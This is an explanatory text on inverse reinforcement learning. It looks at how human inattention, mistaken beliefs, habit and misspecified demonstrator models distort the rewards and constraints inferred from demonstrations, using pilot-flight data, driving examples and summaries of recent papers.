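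They used AUROC to measure how well the score separates deviant flights from normal ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen deviant flight gets a worse score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The learned reward reached 0.941, while a hand-written reward, with 10 points for stability and −200 for extreme deviations, reached 0.685.

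All 3,325 real flights had landed safely without triggering an alarm threshold, so Chen and colleagues made 510 deviant flights by altering normal ones. They changed the vertical speed and engine power in a third of them, exaggerated the drift from the landing path in another third, and added a rolling motion of 5 to 12 degrees during the last minute of the rest. A senior instructor pilot confirmed that the alterations resembled the early signs of real unstable approaches, but did not judge the learned reward.

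The way the researchers selected these flights favours the learned score. They used time in the normal state to decide which flights counted as expert, and kept an altered flight only if the change reduced that time by more than 5 per cent. A score based on that time alone, with no reward learning, reached an AUROC of 0.926. A measure of how many different states a flight visited reached 0.936, and the learned reward improved on this by only 0.005. The hand-written reward's much lower 0.685 therefore mainly shows that it was a poor reward. Chen and colleagues accept that better detection is not the main reason to learn a reward. They value it for showing which part of the procedure a pilot departed from, and when.

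To check whether the reward depended on their choice of experts, they also learned one from the flights with the smoothest recordings. Only 6.2 per cent of flights belonged to both groups, yet the two rewards ranked the 27 states in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the flights outside the original expert group spent 92.6 per cent of their time in the normal state, compared with 95.4 per cent for the experts. Almost any selection of flights would therefore have put that state first.

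The individual weights are harder to interpret. Steady heading and steady speed each have a weight of 1.12, and steady descent has a weight of 0.69. Chen and colleagues explain that expert pilots depart from a steady descent more often, so the method penalises those departures less. But the route crosses a high plateau with turbulent air, and vertical speed may be the hardest of the three to control. The record looks the same whether a pilot cares less about a steady descent or cares about it but cannot hold it in rough air.

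## How human error distorts the recovered reward

Drivers sometimes fail to do what they want, and their mistakes can look like preferences. If the assumed model of behaviour doesn't account for an error, the inferred reward will reflect it.

Suppose a driver who sees a police car speeds past it 5 per cent of the time, and a driver who does not see it speeds 90 per cent of the time, as on an open road. If 30 per cent of police cars go unseen, the share that drivers speed past is

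0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.305

A program built on the assumption that drivers saw every police car calculates their log-odds of speeding near one as log(0.305 / 0.695) = −0.82, but their actual preference is log(0.05 / 0.95) = −2.94. The log-odds on the open road are 2.20, so the program estimates the context-dependent penalty as 3.0 instead of 5.1.

More recordings would only narrow the uncertainty around the wrong value. Inattention also limits how large a penalty the program can infer. If drivers never sped past a police car they had seen, they would still speed past 27 per cent of all police cars, and the inferred log-odds of speeding would be −0.99. The program would therefore infer a penalty of 3.2 for an absolute ban, only slightly more than the 3.0 it infers for drivers who sometimes knowingly break the rule.

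A self-driving car that detects every police car does not need to copy these oversights. With the inferred reward, a planner that always takes the better action would still not speed near police. But if being late made speeding worth 1 unit more, the planner would speed past every police car, whereas a driver who saw them all would speed past only 13 per cent of them.

Errors that affect all choices equally do less damage. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a demonstrator who is noisier than the learner assumes behaves exactly like one with the assumed noise and a smaller reward. Doubling the noise halves every inferred weight, so the best policy stays the same. In constraint inference, the best policy can change, because the learner subtracts the inferred penalty from a nominal reward of fixed size. If speeding has a known nominal reward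 of 2.2 and the true penalty is 5.1, doubling the noise lowers the inferred penalty to 3.7.

### How much a wrong model of the demonstrator matters

No model of human behaviour is exact, and even a slightly wrong model can give a very wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the gap between the real demonstrator and the assumed model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their action probabilities. In any task with continuous actions, and for any set of demonstrations, a demonstrator could exist who is arbitrarily close to the model, yet for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

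Hong and colleagues give the example of a person who can pick any number from 0 to 1 and picks 1. Under the maximum-entropy model, the inferred reward favours high numbers. But the person might prefer low numbers and wildly overrate a tiny interval around 1. Narrowing that interval makes the divergence as small as you like, because the overrating then affects hardly any of the possible choices. The likelihood, however, depends only on the recorded choice, which lies inside the interval. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, since it requires a person whose errors happen to fall exactly on the recorded actions.

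Under an extra condition, they prove a more useful result:

expected squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

The condition is that the logarithm of each action's probability curves downwards as the reward parameters change, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further cannot make the action more likely again. Even a three-by-three grid can break this condition. In an example from Hong and colleagues, moving up from the centre is best when a certain reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so a person who moves up could place either a low or a high value on that reward.

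The bound can also be too loose to help. For the inattentive drivers, the divergence is 0.33. If the program searches log-odds between −2.94 and 2.94, c is 0.0475 for the assumed model, and the bound on the squared error is 14, while the actual squared error is 4.5. An error at the bound would be 3.75 units, enough to make drivers who dislike speeding near police appear to like it.

Hong and colleagues also derived bounds for two errors, short-sightedness and false beliefs about how the environment works. Both bounds grow in proportion to the size of the error, but the multipliers are so large that their experiments are better evidence than the bounds. In their test grids, which had five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, the multiplier for false beliefs is 75,000.

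In the grids, a distant goal was worth 3 and a nearer stopping place was worth 1. Lava was worth nothing and trapped anyone who entered it, and 30 per cent of moves went in the wrong direction. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often this happened and headed for the goal when it was better to stop early. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer reward. As these biases grew, the inferred value of the goal gradually became less accurate. Accuracy also declined gradually in Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, where the program had to infer the position of the landing pad from demonstrators who misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to play.

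Ten people also played Lunar Lander. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways to reach an off-centre pad. Hong and colleagues trained a single policy to imitate all ten and treated it as the true demonstrator. They then inferred the pad's position with a series of models that mixed this policy with near-optimal play. The error in the inferred position fell as the share of the human policy in the model increased.

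This series of models was designed to end at the exact truth. Researchers who study real drivers do not know the truth, so they cannot build such a series, and they might correct one bias while leaving another that had been offsetting it. The test also involved only one number, the position of the pad, not a penalty that depends on context.

### Mistakes that reveal the reward

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, were more pessimistic about wrong models but found that human mistakes can be useful. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality by changing the equation a planner uses to compute values. For example, an optimist overestimates the chance of good outcomes, and a person with an illusion of control treats random events as more predictable than they are.

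A perfectly rational driver can be a poor source of information, because perfect obedience to a rule does not show how large the penalty for breaking it is. A driver who follows the maximum-entropy model makes mistakes, and their rate does show the size of the penalty. Such a driver speeds 4.7 per cent of the time if holding back is better by 3 units, and 1.8 per cent if it is better by 4. Chan and colleagues prove that in some tasks rational behaviour gives no information about the reward, while behaviour under the maximum-entropy model determines it completely.

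In tests on 20 small random environments, seven of the eight kinds of irrationality had at least one strength at which, given enough data, demonstrations revealed more about the reward than rational ones did. The comparison used the best strength of each kind, so it shows that mistakes can help but not that they usually do.

They also simulated a driver merging between two slower cars. The driver planned 3, 5 or 7 steps ahead, each a tenth of a second long, and gave one of four weights to keeping up speed. A driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight. With 3 or 5 steps, a driver who put enough weight on speed recklessly left the road to overtake the car in front, which revealed the weight.

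| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Similarity of inferred and true weights | Return from the inferred weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the true weight. Assigning equal probability to four weights scores 1.386, so the program learned almost nothing from the 7-step demonstrations. The last two columns come from Levine and Koltun's approximation, with returns scaled so that the best driving scores 1 and going straight at constant speed scores 0. Weights with a similarity of only 0.350 still earned 86 per cent of the best return, so here too a wrong reward produced good driving. The experiment also made recovery easier by giving the program the driver's exact planning horizon and by starting the search behind the last two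 columns from the true weights.

If the program models the driver's irrationality incorrectly, the benefit disappears. When Chan and colleagues applied the standard maximum-entropy model to people with other biases, the result could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. For instance, a short-sighted person may go to a small reward nearby because they don't plan far enough ahead to consider the larger one. The program then assigns the small reward nearly the same value as the large one. In many cases, it was enough to model the right kind of bias, even with the wrong strength.

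Chan and colleagues' results look worse than Hong and colleagues' partly because log loss penalises misplaced confidence as well as inaccuracy. Suppose a program starts with equal probabilities on just two possible log-odds for the inattentive drivers, the true −2.94 and the wrong −0.82. After demonstrations with 100 police cars, the odds would favour the wrong value by more than 100 trillion to one, whereas without any demonstrations they would at least have stayed even.

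### Inferring what the driver noticed

One remedy is to model attention directly. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, assume that a driver picks a few objects to think about and then plans as if nothing else were there. The probability of picking a set of objects C in situation s is

P(C | s) ∝ exp( V(s, C) − |C| + H(s, C) )

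V is what the resulting plan would earn in the real scene, |C| is the number of objects, which represents mental effort, and H is the driver's bias towards or against noticing certain things. A driver from a warm region might have a negative bias for ice. The method finds the biases that make the recorded driving most probable, summing over all the sets of objects the driver could have had in mind.

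The researchers simulated 1,000 drivers on small grids with parked cars, traffic cones and ice, and recorded 125 trips by each. The method recovered the biases for ice and cones well, but the bias for parked cars less well. A driver loses 100 points for hitting a parked car and 10 for hitting a cone, so V makes almost every driver attend to parked cars, and the bias has little effect on their driving. Biases about the most dangerous objects may therefore be the hardest to measure.

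Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to reproduce the behavior of a driver who tended to overlook ice. Banerjee and colleagues gave the method the true reward and let it both add bonuses for driving on ice and adjust the noise and discounting. The best-fitting model drove erratically and sometimes missed the goal. It also mostly crossed one of two ice patches, though the original driver had crossed both about equally often.

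A more flexible reward could match how often drivers take each action in each state, but it might still give the wrong frequencies for sequences of actions over a whole trip, because someone who has overlooked a hazard often goes on overlooking it. Suppose each driver in the police example makes two decisions beside the same police car and either sees it both times or misses it both times. Drivers would then speed at both decisions 24 per cent of the time. Under a fixed reward, with the same state each time, the decisions would be independent and the figure would be 9 per cent. The higher figure suggests inattention but doesn't prove it, because the same pattern would appear if 30 per cent of drivers saw the police and did not care.

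For a more realistic test, Banerjee and colleagues used ten traffic scenes recorded by the self-driving car company Waymo. In each scene, simulated drivers drove among vehicles that followed their recorded paths. There were 215 of these drivers, each attending to one other vehicle at a time. The method recovered each driver's biases from 80 short trips, or about 12 minutes of driving. However, the drivers' behaviour came from the same model that the method used to interpret it. The method also takes the reward as known and assumes that attention stays fixed for a whole trip, so it cannot represent a driver who notices a police car late and then brakes.

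*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) changes the demonstrator's attention while leaving the reward unknown. People first demonstrate a task without guidance, then repeat it after someone points them to features that the first demonstrations left unclear. The method assumes that the reward stays the same but that people follow it more reliably for the features they are attending to. In the police example, if a reminder reduced the share of unseen police cars from 30 to 5 per cent, speeding near police would fall from 30.5 to about 9 per cent. The assumption of an unchanged reward is doubtful here because drivers might also take the reminder as an instruction to obey.

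### Preferences and beliefs

People also make mistakes because they hold false beliefs. Suppose speeding past a police car is worth 3 units and half of those who do it are fined. For one driver, a fine is worth −10 units, but he believes the chance of getting one is only 10 per cent. For another, a fine is worth −2 units, and she knows the true chance. Both expect to lose 1 unit on average from fines, so both speed 88 per cent of the time. If the police then convinced everyone that a fine was certain, the first driver would almost never speed, while the second would still speed 73 per cent of the time.

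In their 2026 survey of inferring preferences and beliefs, Rawat and Rust count 50,401 unknowns in a task with 100 states and 5 actions: 400 for the reward, 50,000 for beliefs about what each action leads to, and 1 for the discount factor. The choice probabilities supply only 400 numbers, so determining all the unknowns requires information or assumptions from outside the data.

Economists usually assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust point out that inverse reinforcement learning methods that learn directly from recorded transitions implicitly rely on the same assumption, even though they never estimate those probabilities. Under this assumption, the driver who underestimates the chance of a fine would appear indifferent to fines.

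Researchers can instead fix the reward and infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues, who assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. Given that reward and some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, the direction of each serve shows how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues attribute the players' poor choices to distorted beliefs. This works because the players clearly want to win. A driver's reward is much less certain, since it may combine haste, comfort, fear of fines and respect for the law.

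Some methods infer a person's reward and the source of their errors together. Gong and Zhang (2020), cited in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025), infer the reward along with the person's mistaken beliefs about how the environment works. In a 2020 study of YouTube comments, discussed by Rawat and Rust, Hoiles and colleagues infer a reward along with the effort that attention requires. They assume that people ration their attention optimally, weighing the risk of an oversight against the effort of avoiding it. That assumption would not fit a driver who misses a police car out of habit.

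### Hidden constraints and false ones

Human error can affect constraint inference methods in two ways, because they typically assume that demonstrators never break the constraint and that they otherwise do nearly as well as possible. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) states both assumptions and assumes the reward is known.

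Slips and inattention break the assumption that demonstrators obey constraints, and hide real constraints. As with deliberate speeding, a single violation makes a strict method drop a ban, and the violation rate determines the size of an inferred penalty. If drivers would never knowingly speed past police but do so by accident once in 100 times, the inferred log-odds of speeding past police are −4.6, and an extra 5 units of reward would outweigh the rule. If they sped past 30 per cent of police cars because they didn't see them, an extra 1 unit would be enough.

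Habit violates the assumption of near-optimal behaviour and creates false constraints. Suppose a driver's usual road is worth 9, and a new road worth 10 has opened. The driver has never considered changing and takes the old road on 20 commutes. As in the earlier two-route example, banning the better road makes the driver's choices more probable. It raises their log-likelihood by 26, mostly because the model counts one decision 20 times. If the model treated the commutes as a single choice, the gain would be only 1.3.

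A method would avoid this false ban if it allowed drivers to fall short of the best permitted route by up to 1 unit of reward. It could then account for nobody taking the new road without inferring a ban. But it would also miss a real ban on any road that is better by 1 unit or less.

People who are still learning cause a similar problem, because they may not have tried the better option yet. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied learners whose average loss per decision shrinks towards zero. They prove that an observer can keep up with such a learner simply by assuming that its latest action in each situation is the best one. With a single repeated choice and rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total loss is at most 1 more than the learner's.

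Even with unlimited data, the observer may not learn how much worse the other actions are. A learner may give up on a bad road after a trip or two, and the record then looks the same whether the road was slightly worse or disastrous. Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a guarantee for the size of the rewards if the learner keeps making mistakes as the maximum-entropy model describes, and if the noise scale and the sum of rewards are known. None of these guarantees covers the driver who never tries the new road, because that driver's loss stays at 1 unit per trip.

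Sometimes the demonstrator knows about the better option but cannot use it. *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) considers people who operate robots through awkward controls or with a blocked view. If a joystick moves a robot arm along only one axis at a time, every demonstration has square corners, and a program might conclude that diagonal movements are forbidden. The robot would then avoid diagonal movements, although only the joystick prevented them. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes that an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare duties or a lack of usable transport.

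Inattention can also produce false constraints when the driver overlooks an opportunity, such as an empty faster lane. A change in the available options can expose some of these errors. If roadworks close the habitual driver's usual road and the driver switches to the new one, the inferred ban on the new road was false. If the driver takes a long detour instead, a real ban becomes more likely, although the driver may not know that the new road exists.
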